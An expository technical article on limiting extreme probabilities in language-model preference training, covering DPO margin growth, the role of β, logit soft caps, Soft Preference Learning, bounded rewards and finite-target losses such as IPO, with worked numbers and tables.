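# Limits on extreme probabilities and update size in preference training

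## How preference training produces extreme probabilities

Developers use preference training to make a language model favour responses that people or automated judges chose over alternatives. It normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it mainly affects style and tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Preference training is appealing partly because comparing responses is easier than writing them. A reader who could not write a good summary of a long forum thread can usually tell which of two summaries is better.

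A preference comparison records which response won but not by how much, and the most common training objectives keep rewarding larger gaps in probability between the winner and the loser. Practitioners respond by scaling or capping the model's raw scores, giving the objective a finite target, or clipping the updates. These methods limit different quantities, and "extreme probability" can refer to any of several, so it helps to start with how a language model assigns probabilities.

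### From token logits to the probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every step the network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token logit, z, and the softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing the formula for one token's probability by the formula for another's gives p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j). The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. Finite logits never produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because that would require an infinite difference between logits.

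The probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) · …

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the model, which this literature calls the policy. Long products of probabilities are awkward to handle, so people add their logarithms instead. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. A 200-token response in which every token had probability 0.5 would have a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, or a log-probability of −139 nats, before any preference training. Sequence probabilities this small are therefore normal, and what matters is how much preference training changes them.

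### Two routes from comparisons to a trained model

Preference training uses a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses Anthropic dialogue data with 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred.

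To get from such labels to numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r and sets the probability of a win to

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function. This is softmax again, with two responses in place of a vocabulary, and it behaves the same way. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99, and no finite difference gives 1.

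The older route has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the pairs. They then apply reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the trained model generates, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model drifts. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the trained model within the range of responses where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output, which might otherwise collapse to single high-reward answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

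Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result, that the policy which maximises the objective above has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a normalising constant. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The constant depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward, and a developer can compute it from the two models' probabilities without training anything else. Now define the margin as

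Δ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

This is the growth, relative to the reference model, of the log-probability gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Substituting the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula turns the predicted preference into σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss on one pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

The scaled margin βΔ is the preference logit. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO, but adds that DPO and related methods are still widely used because they are simple. These methods also make it easiest to see where extreme probabilities come from, because the whole calculation is in one formula.

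### Why the margin keeps growing

Differentiating the loss with respect to Δ gives a slope of

−β σ(−βΔ)

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so Δ is 0 and the slope of the loss is −β/2. As Δ grows, the slope, −βσ(−βΔ), flattens because σ(−βΔ) is 1 minus the predicted preference, which approaches 1. The slope never reaches zero because the sigmoid is always positive, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss.

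The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is this slope times the difference between the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). Each step favours the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. The weighting also means that DPO already slows training on a pair as the model learns to rank it correctly, but never stops it completely.

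Treating Δ as a single number that follows its own gradient gives an estimate of how quickly the margin grows for one pair. Under this assumption, βΔ + exp(βΔ) rises linearly with training time, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of time. Going from a predicted preference of 0.99 to 0.999 takes nearly nine times as long as reaching 0.99 did. The estimate ignores the parameters that real networks share between pairs, but it suggests why runs of ordinary length end at finite margins even though the optimum is infinite.

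The labels determine whether the optimum is finite. Suppose many people judged the same pair and a fraction q of them chose y_w. The average slope of the loss is then β(σ(βΔ) − q), which is zero when the predicted preference σ(βΔ) equals q. With q = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the margin Δ settles at about 14 nats. If everyone chose y_w, so that q = 1, no finite margin makes the slope zero and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

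The preference labels for a pair of responses are usually unanimous. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* that preference datasets commonly hold only a binary label for each pair, and conclude that DPO trains until the predicted preference reaches 1, which requires an infinite log-ratio. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, also treat deterministic preferences as the usual case. Labels are unanimous because two long responses to a prompt are practically unique texts that someone judges only once, so the observed win rate can only be 0 or 1. Extra annotators help less than one might hope. If 80% of people would choose y_w, three independent annotators would still all agree about 52% of the time.

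A model that cannot fit every pair at once has a finite optimum. If similar pairs have opposite labels and the model cannot tell them apart, their slopes cancel at a finite margin, as they do for the pair with 80% agreement. Likewise, the coefficients in logistic regression diverge only when the data are perfectly separable. But a language model with billions of parameters can probably memorise much of a fixed set of pairs, which puts it close to the separable case.

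### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty fails to prevent extreme probabilities when one response, y, is always preferred to another, y′. The Bradley-Terry model then requires r(y) − r(y′) to be infinite. In the optimal policy, the probability of y′ relative to y equals its reference value times exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))/β), so it is zero for every positive β, however large. Comparing the two terms of the objective gives the same result, because putting all the probability on y incurs a finite KL penalty of β · (−log π_ref(y)), while the reward gap is unbounded. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats the derivation and also concludes that the policy overfits whatever the KL coefficient.

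The problem gets worse with finite data, according to Azar and colleagues. If the true preference is 0.8, a few labels can still easily produce an estimate of 1, and the optimal policy for that estimate gives y′ a probability of zero because of sampling error. They expect this to matter especially for language models, where the number of possible prompts and responses is enormous.

Azar and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less prone to extreme probabilities. The ideal reward gap is infinite there too, but a regularised reward model underfits and gives moderate rewards, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Lambert describes the common practice of training reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which presumably also helps keep rewards moderate. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it may converge to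 deterministic choices, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). As a remedy, Azar and colleagues proposed a loss called IPO, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes as a way to mitigate overfitting in methods built on Bradley-Terry.

These results describe the optimum, which a real training run may never get close to. Azar and colleagues list early stopping as a standard way to curtail the overfitting. Some evidence also suggests that DPO can behave well for as long as people usually train it. Rafailov and colleagues ran it to convergence on a movie-review task, with β at four values between 0.05 and 5, and it earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. That result would be unlikely if DPO's regularisation had simply failed. On a dialogue task, they saw performance decline slightly late in training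 and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. The theory establishes that DPO has no stopping point of its own on one-sided labels, but how close a particular run gets to extreme probabilities depends on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

### What a margin of 46 nats looks like

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. If training brings the predicted preference for some pair to 0.99, then βΔ = log(0.99/0.01) = log 99 ≈ 4.6, and the margin Δ is ten times that, about 46 nats. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is then 99¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ times what it was in the reference model.

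In general, this factor equals the predicted odds raised to the power 1/β, here 99¹⁰, so it depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the value the same team used for summarisation, a predicted preference of 0.99 needs only 9.2 nats, a factor of about 9,800. The table below keeps β = 0.1 and assumes two responses of 200 tokens each.

| Predicted preference | Preference logit βΔ | Margin Δ (nats) | Change in likelihood ratio | Nats per token | Size of the slope |
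|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 22 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 69 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

A factor of 9 × 10¹⁹ can arise without any single token's probability becoming extreme. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, it comes to 0.23 nats per token. If the two responses contributed equally, a token with a probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.56 in the chosen response and fall to 0.45 in the rejected one.

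At least three quantities can be extreme, and one can be extreme without the others. The predicted preference, σ(βΔ), is the model's implied probability that one response wins a comparison, and a value of 0.99 is high but not unusual. The sequence-probability ratio compares two whole texts, and it becomes enormous well before the predicted preference is close to certainty. The probability of a single token in its context determines how often the model produces that token when sampled, and it hardly moves when the change is spread evenly across tokens.

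The model's next-token distributions can also move a great deal, depending on how the 46 nats are spread across the tokens. When two responses share an opening, the shared tokens have the same probabilities in both and cancel out of Δ. If the first 150 of the 200 tokens are the same, the remaining 50 account for an average of 0.92 nats each. If the responses differ only in the last token, "yes" against "no", that token accounts for all 46 nats. The gap between the two token logits has to grow by 46, and if the reference model gave each word a probability of one half, the rejected word ends up with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The margin is the same in all of these cases and the predicted preference is always 0.99, so neither number can show whether the model's next-token distributions have collapsed.

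A probability cannot exceed 1, so the chosen response can add at most −log π_ref(y_w|x) to the margin, which is 139 nats for the response made of 0.5-probability tokens. The rejected response's contribution has no such bound, so if the margin grows without limit, the rejected response's probability must approach zero. A growing margin does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the preference logit unchanged, and in practice both often fall during DPO, an effect called likelihood displacement.

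Developers can limit this chain at different points. They can scale or squash the token logits inside the model or the preference logit inside the sigmoid. They can change the objective's target so that the slope reaches zero at a finite margin. They can also restrict each update, which controls how far the model moves in one step but does not determine where it ends up after many steps.

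## The case for scaling or capping logits

Preference training involves two kinds of logits, and limiting one does not limit the other. The preference logit, βΔ, appears only in the loss, and a developer rescales it by changing β. The token logits are part of the model, and scaling or capping them changes how raw scores become next-token probabilities.

Raising β is the simplest way to get smaller margins. At β = 0.01, a predicted preference of 0.99 requires a margin of 460 nats, compared with 46 nats at β = 0.1 in the earlier example. The usual explanation is that a larger β strengthens the KL penalty, which ties the model more tightly to its reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) adds a statistical explanation. Kruzhilov writes β as λ/s, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and s measures the noise in annotators' judgements. Less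 noise means a larger β, so a smaller margin corresponds to the same level of agreement. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio, so one cannot tell from preference data alone whether a good value of β reflects the noise or the penalty.

### β also changes the size of each step

Using β as a limit is a problem because β also multiplies the gradient. The slope of the DPO loss starts at −β/2, so halving β halves the initial gradient. Kruzhilov confirmed this on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. He trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so a smaller gradient meant a smaller step.

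In his runs, β did more than control how close the model stayed to the reference model. Lowering it at first let the model move further away, but lowering it more kept the model closer. Averaged over four or five random seeds, the final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.35 at β = 0.001 and 0.04 at β = 0.0005.

Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall with a simple model of when training stops. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once the size of the slope falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run all at once. Training then stops where

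β σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), this means 1 + exp(βΔ) = β/τ, and the stopping margin is

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The stopping margin is positive only when β is greater than 2τ. At or below 2τ, the initial slope of β/2 is already within the tolerance, so under the model training never starts. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, increasing β has two opposing effects. It keeps the slope above the tolerance until the predicted preference is closer to 1, but it also reduces the margin needed to reach any given predicted preference. These effects balance where the derivative of Δ* with respect to β is zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this condition is log v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59. The margin therefore peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then shrinks roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

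Under the same equation, the predicted preference at the stopping point is 1 − τ/β. Raising β therefore always makes this preference more extreme, even where it makes the margin smaller. The table below compares the formula with Kruzhilov's measurements on held-out pairs. It uses τ = 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to his two estimates of 5.99 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.37 × 10⁻⁴.

| β | Stopping margin from the formula (nats) | Predicted preference at that margin | Observed mean margin (nats) | Observed KL per token |
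|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 0.5 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.70 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 0.80 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 0.94 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 0.992 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.994 | no run | no run |
| 0.3 | 21 | 0.998 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula's margins are much larger than the observed ones because it describes a single idealised pair, while the observed figures average over about 1,900 validation pairs. Kruzhilov therefore keeps only the shape of the formula's curve and scales its height by a free factor of about 0.35. The rescaled curve still fits only roughly, giving about 95 nats against the observed 75 at β = 0.01, and about 7 against 12 at β = 0.3. The observed margins also have a long upper tail that the averages don't show. At β = 0.0025 the mean margin was 152 nats and the median 87, but 5% of pairs had margins above roughly 700.

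At β = 0.001, in the dead zone, the formula predicts no movement, yet the mean margin reached 28 nats, more than at β = 0.075. The formula captures the peak and the decline after it, but it predicts no learning where learning is only slow. Kruzhilov also points out that his two estimates of τ come from the same set of runs, so their agreement is only a check of internal consistency.

Most developers use values of β to the right of the curve's peak. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. In Kruzhilov's sweep, raising β across that range reduces both the margin and the KL divergence, as the usual explanation predicts. But a large β can prevent useful learning. At β = 0.3, the KL divergence was only 0.01 per token, so the model had barely changed.

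### Separating margin from step size

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so two runs with similar losses can have very different margins. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, then again with β doubled and the learning rate halved. The two validation losses differed by at most 0.005 nats from the first epoch onwards, but by the end the KL divergence was 0.81 per token in the first run and 0.28 in the second. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

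The losses match only approximately, and how closely they match depends on the data. A similar comparison on HelpSteer3 gave nearly equal losses but a tenfold difference in KL divergence, though it used only one seed. On a noisier dialogue dataset, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 nats early in training.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and shift it so that it equals zero at Δ = 0. He calls the result the centered-softplus loss:

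(1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2)

Its slope is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. If training again stops when the slope's size reaches a tolerance τ, the stopping margin becomes

Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ)

This margin is proportional to 1/β and has no dead zone or peak. A developer can then set the margin's scale with β and the step size with the learning rate.

With unanimous labels, the new loss still lets the margin grow without limit, because dividing a loss by a constant and shifting it does not move its minimum. Under SGD, the two losses produce the same updates if the new loss uses β times the original learning rate. Kruzhilov compared them over eight paired seeds on HelpSteer3 and found no statistically significant difference in downstream scores, and he does not claim better performance. As β approaches zero, the new loss becomes −Δ/2, which has a constant slope, and his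 runs with this version were less stable than the others. A positive β is therefore still needed to slow training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

The practical effect of multiplying gradients by β depends on the optimiser. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying every gradient by β scales both quantities equally, so β cancels. This fails only when gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, becomes significant. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this constant halves the step at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and at β ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2.

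Values of β between 0.01 and 0.2 are far above both thresholds, so with AdamW, β mostly behaves as expected, and the peak in the SGD sweep should not be a concern at ordinary settings. The dead zone does reappear at extremely small values. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed close to the reference, while a model with β = 10⁻³ clearly learned.

### Temperature and soft caps

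Changing β leaves the softmax alone. To act on next-token probabilities directly, a developer can divide every token logit by a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order. With T = 2, odds of 10,000 to 1 between two tokens become 100 to 1. Developers usually set the temperature when they sample from a finished model, so it changes the output without changing what the model learned. A fixed temperature during training would not bound the probabilities, because the network could compensate by producing larger logits.

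A soft cap does impose a bound. It replaces each logit z with

c · tanh(z/c)

where c is the cap. For small values of z/c, the tanh function is close to a straight line, so the cap hardly changes small logits. Large ones approach c or −c without reaching either. Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, trace the technique to work by Bello and colleagues from 2017 and to Google's Gemma 2 models. They describe it as an adaptive temperature, since it compresses large logits more than small ones.

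The cap also multiplies the gradient that reaches the raw logit z by 1 − tanh²(z/c), which is 1 at z = 0, 0.42 at z = c and 0.07 at z = 2c. A logit at twice the cap therefore gets only 7% of the gradient that would otherwise push it further. The same reduction applies in the other direction, so a very large logit is also slow to come back down if later training examples contradict it. A hard cutoff at c would be worse in this respect, because the gradient beyond it would be zero.

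Developers mainly use soft caps to keep training stable. Rybakov and colleagues applied one to attention logits, the scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. When these scores grow too large, nearly all the attention goes to one token and training can diverge. They trained an 830-million-parameter language model at increasing learning rates to see where each method failed. The unmodified model trained at 0.006 but diverged at 0.008. Halving the attention logits let the model train at 0.008, and capping them at 50 let it train at 0.04.

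The cap did not measurably worsen perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, when the team trained at an ordinary learning rate on 200 billion tokens. The capped model reached a perplexity of 11.24, against 11.19 without the cap, with a margin of error of 0.1 (lower is better). This is good evidence for capping attention logits during pretraining, but it is little evidence for or against capping token logits during preference training, where the aim would be to limit probabilities that the loss keeps pushing apart.

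### What a cap on token logits allows

Gemma 2 also caps its token logits. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), the cap is applied after the unembedding, the layer that converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. The cap is set at 30, which is a loose limit.

Capped logits lie between −c and c, so the gap between any two of them is less than 2c, and the odds between two tokens are less than e^(2c). The highest possible probability for one token comes from putting it at c and all the others at −c. With V tokens in the vocabulary, that gives

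p_max = 1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−2c))

The table below evaluates both limits for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma 2's.

| Cap c | Limit on the odds between two tokens | Limit on the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.08 |
| 8.5 | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.9995 |
| 30 | 10²⁶ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

In the earlier example, two responses differ only in their last token, "yes" against "no", with a margin of 46 nats. A cap of 30 would permit this change because it allows a gap of up to 60 nats between two tokens, while a cap of 10 would prevent it by limiting the gap to 20. But if training spreads the same 46 nats evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability changes only slightly, and even a cap of 10 would do little to prevent it.

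A much tighter cap would make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With c = 5, no token could have a probability above 0.08, but many tokens in normal writing, such as the second half of a split word, should have a probability close to 1. With this vocabulary, the cap must be at least about 8.5 for the top token to reach 0.99, and that still allows odds of 24 million to one between two tokens. No value of c allows confident predictions where they are right and prevents them where preference training has gone too far, because the cap applies in every context.

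In principle, any cap puts a finite limit on the margin. At c = 30, the log-probability of a single token cannot fall below about −72 nats, and that of a 200-token response cannot fall below about −14,500. A margin of 46 nats is a tiny fraction of that. The loss also has no stopping point under a cap, because its slope with respect to the raw logits shrinks without reaching zero, so the raw logits can keep growing while the probabilities approach their limits.

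A developer could apply the same function to the preference logit instead, replacing βΔ in the loss with c·tanh(βΔ/c). With c = 4.6, the predicted preference could never exceed 0.99. Training would still push the margin Δ upward, because the loss would keep falling slightly as Δ increased. The function also flattens for large negative values, which would weaken the gradient on the badly misranked pairs that DPO normally weights most.

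A cap like Gemma 2's therefore keeps logits from growing to numerical extremes, but still leaves ample room for a next-token distribution to collapse. The choice of optimiser can also affect how fast token logits grow. Lau and Su (*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, 2026) reduced that growth when pretraining a model of about a billion parameters by changing how the optimiser updates the final layer. The pretraining experiments don't measure what a cap does in preference training. Measuring that would require varying c while holding the data, β and the learning rate fixed.

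### Controlling diversity separately from the reference model

Caps and ordinary temperatures act on one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective so that the distribution over whole responses is flatter. They are concerned that training can produce extreme probabilities even when people disagree about which response is better.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response, 20% prefer another, and the reference model finds both equally likely. With β = 0.1, the optimal DPO margin is finite, but it is the 14 nats calculated earlier, or odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one. The model therefore almost never produces the response that a fifth of people prefer.

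Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities. The entropy H(π) measures how spread out the model's responses are. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the model's own responses, so it is high when the model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The KL divergence is the second minus the first:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

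A single coefficient β therefore controls both how varied the responses are and how closely they follow the reference model. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each its own coefficient and maximises

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β recovers the standard objective. The corresponding loss on a preference pair, which needs no separate reward model, is

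−log σ(α · log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β · log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The optimal policy is the optimal DPO policy with each response's probability raised to the power β/α and the results rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. In the 80/20 example, a global temperature of 2 reduces the odds from about a million to one to about a thousand to one. At a global temperature of 10, where α = 1, the model reproduces the 80/20 split.

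Doubling β in DPO from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the exponent on people's preferences from 10 to 5 but leaves the reference model's distribution unchanged. Soft Preference Learning with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 makes the same reduction and also flattens the reference distribution by taking its square root, so it can produce more varied responses than a larger β would.

As in DPO, unanimous labels have no finite optimum under this loss, but the method reduces the trained model's log-probability gap at any given level of predicted preference. If the reference model's gap is 10 nats in favour of the chosen response, DPO with β = 0.1 reaches a predicted preference of 0.99 when the trained model's gap is 56 nats, while Soft Preference Learning with α = 0.2 reaches it at 28 nats. Real training runs end at finite margins, so halving the gap could make a practical difference. But a larger α also increases the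 gradient, so under plain SGD it has the same side effect on step size that Kruzhilov found for β.

Sampling from a DPO model at a higher temperature adds variety with less compute, but it can damage the text. Raising the ordinary temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and in a long response some of those tokens will be nonsense. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. A global temperature, which rescales the probabilities of whole responses, preserves their ranking, whereas an ordinary temperature can reorder them.

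The team compared the two approaches more systematically by training Mistral-7B, an open language model, on dialogue preferences with β = 0.1 and sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with an ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. In six, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. Quality still fell at high global temperatures, and the best results came at settings well short of reproducing people's preferences in proportion. This is likely due in part to label noise, since annotators disagreed 37% of the time on this dataset, and favouring the majority removes some of the error where disagreement comes from mistakes.

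### Accuracy and calibration

More varied responses help most when a model can try a problem many times and the answers can be checked. Slocum and colleagues tested this on 200-problem samples from two mathematics benchmarks, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH, with 128 attempts per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO at temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.2 |
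|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |

On the hard GSM8K problems, a global temperature of 1.1 raised the success rate by almost 10 points over DPO, partly because DPO wasted attempts repeating solutions. Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K. But a global temperature of 1.2 did worse than DPO on the same problems. On MATH, 1.2 did better than 1.1, but the lead over DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.1 was only about one point, which could easily be noise in a sample this small. With an added sampling rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did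 best on the hard MATH problems.

With a single attempt on easy problems, DPO scored 34%, compared with 24% for the gentler of the two global temperatures. A model that concentrates probability on its best guess has an advantage when it gets only one guess, so the case for flattening the distribution depends on how people will use the model.

Calibration is more directly related to extreme next-token probabilities. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They compared the probability each model assigned to the letters A to D with how often its answers were correct. DPO made calibration noticeably worse than before preference training. Global temperatures above 1 improved calibration,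 which soon became better than the starting model's, while accuracy stayed about the same. Temperatures slightly above 1 gave both better accuracy and better calibration than DPO.

These results show that preference training can make a model overconfident about a single token, and that flattening the distribution during training can correct this. However, multiple-choice questions may not require retraining. An answer letter is one token, so errors from ordinary temperature scaling can't accumulate over a long sequence, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that it corrects such cases well. The case for their method is stronger when a response runs to many tokens and has to stay coherent.

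## The case for a finite target or a bounded reward

Changing the training objective is more selective than capping token logits, because it can limit how far a comparison moves the model without restricting its other predictions. The argument for it starts with the KL-regularised objective from reinforcement learning, whose optimum stays moderate as long as rewards are bounded.

### Bounded rewards

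Relative to the reference model, the optimal policy changes the odds between two responses by a factor of exp((r − r′)/β). If all rewards lie within a range of width R, this factor is at most

e^(R/β)

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), a margin of 10 nats. In the earlier example of two responses that differ only in a final "yes" or "no", the rejected word would keep a probability of at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻²⁰ at a margin of 46 nats.

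Bounding the rewards also limits the strength of the preferences they can represent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if rewards differ by at most 1, no response can beat another more than σ(1) = 73% of the time. Representing a 99% win rate requires a range of 4.6, which brings the limit on the margin back to 46 nats. A developer who sets R = 1 must either believe that annotators are this noisy or accept that training will understate clear preferences.

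When there is a separate reward model, a developer can bound the reward by squashing the model's scores, for example by subtracting the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt and passing the difference through a sigmoid. This gives a reward between 0 and 1. If two responses score 5 and 8 points above the baseline, their squashed rewards are 0.993 and 0.9997. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then shifts the log-odds between them by 0.06 nats, compared with 30 nats for the raw scores. The sigmoid compresses differences between extreme scores far more than differences between scores near the baseline, while raising β would shrink all differences in the same proportion.

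Whether squashing high scores helps depends on how reliable those scores are. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes overoptimisation, in which a model drifts towards responses unlike those in the training data, where the reward model is inaccurate. The responses' scores keep rising while their true quality falls. If very high scores mostly come from such errors, ignoring the differences between them does little harm. If they are accurate, squashing them removes the incentive to turn a good answer into an excellent one.

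### Losses with a finite target

DPO has no separate score to squash, so a developer has to change the loss. The simplest change is label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability 0.9, say, instead of 1. The loss then has the same form as it would for a pair on which 90% of people agree. Its slope is zero when the predicted preference equals 0.9, which happens at Δ = log(9)/β, or about 22 nats at β = 0.1.

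Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, a loss with a lower target. They replaced the Bradley-Terry reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so R = 1 and no optimal margin can exceed 1/β. For a single pair with unanimous labels, the chosen response beats a random draw from the pair 75% of the time, counting a tie with itself as half a win, and the rejected response does so 25% of the time. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β gives IPO's target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1.

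The table compares the three losses for one pair with unanimous labels and β = 0.1.

| Objective | Loss | Slope with respect to Δ | Margin where the slope is zero | Change in likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | −βσ(−βΔ) | none | unlimited |
| DPO with label smoothing of 0.1 | −0.9 log σ(βΔ) − 0.1 log σ(−βΔ) | β(σ(βΔ) − 0.9) | 22 nats | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 2(Δ − 1/(2β)) | 5 nats | 148 |

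A finite target can still be large. The smoothed loss, for example, would have a target of 5 nats only if the smoothing were 0.38, as if annotators had mislabelled 38% of the pairs.

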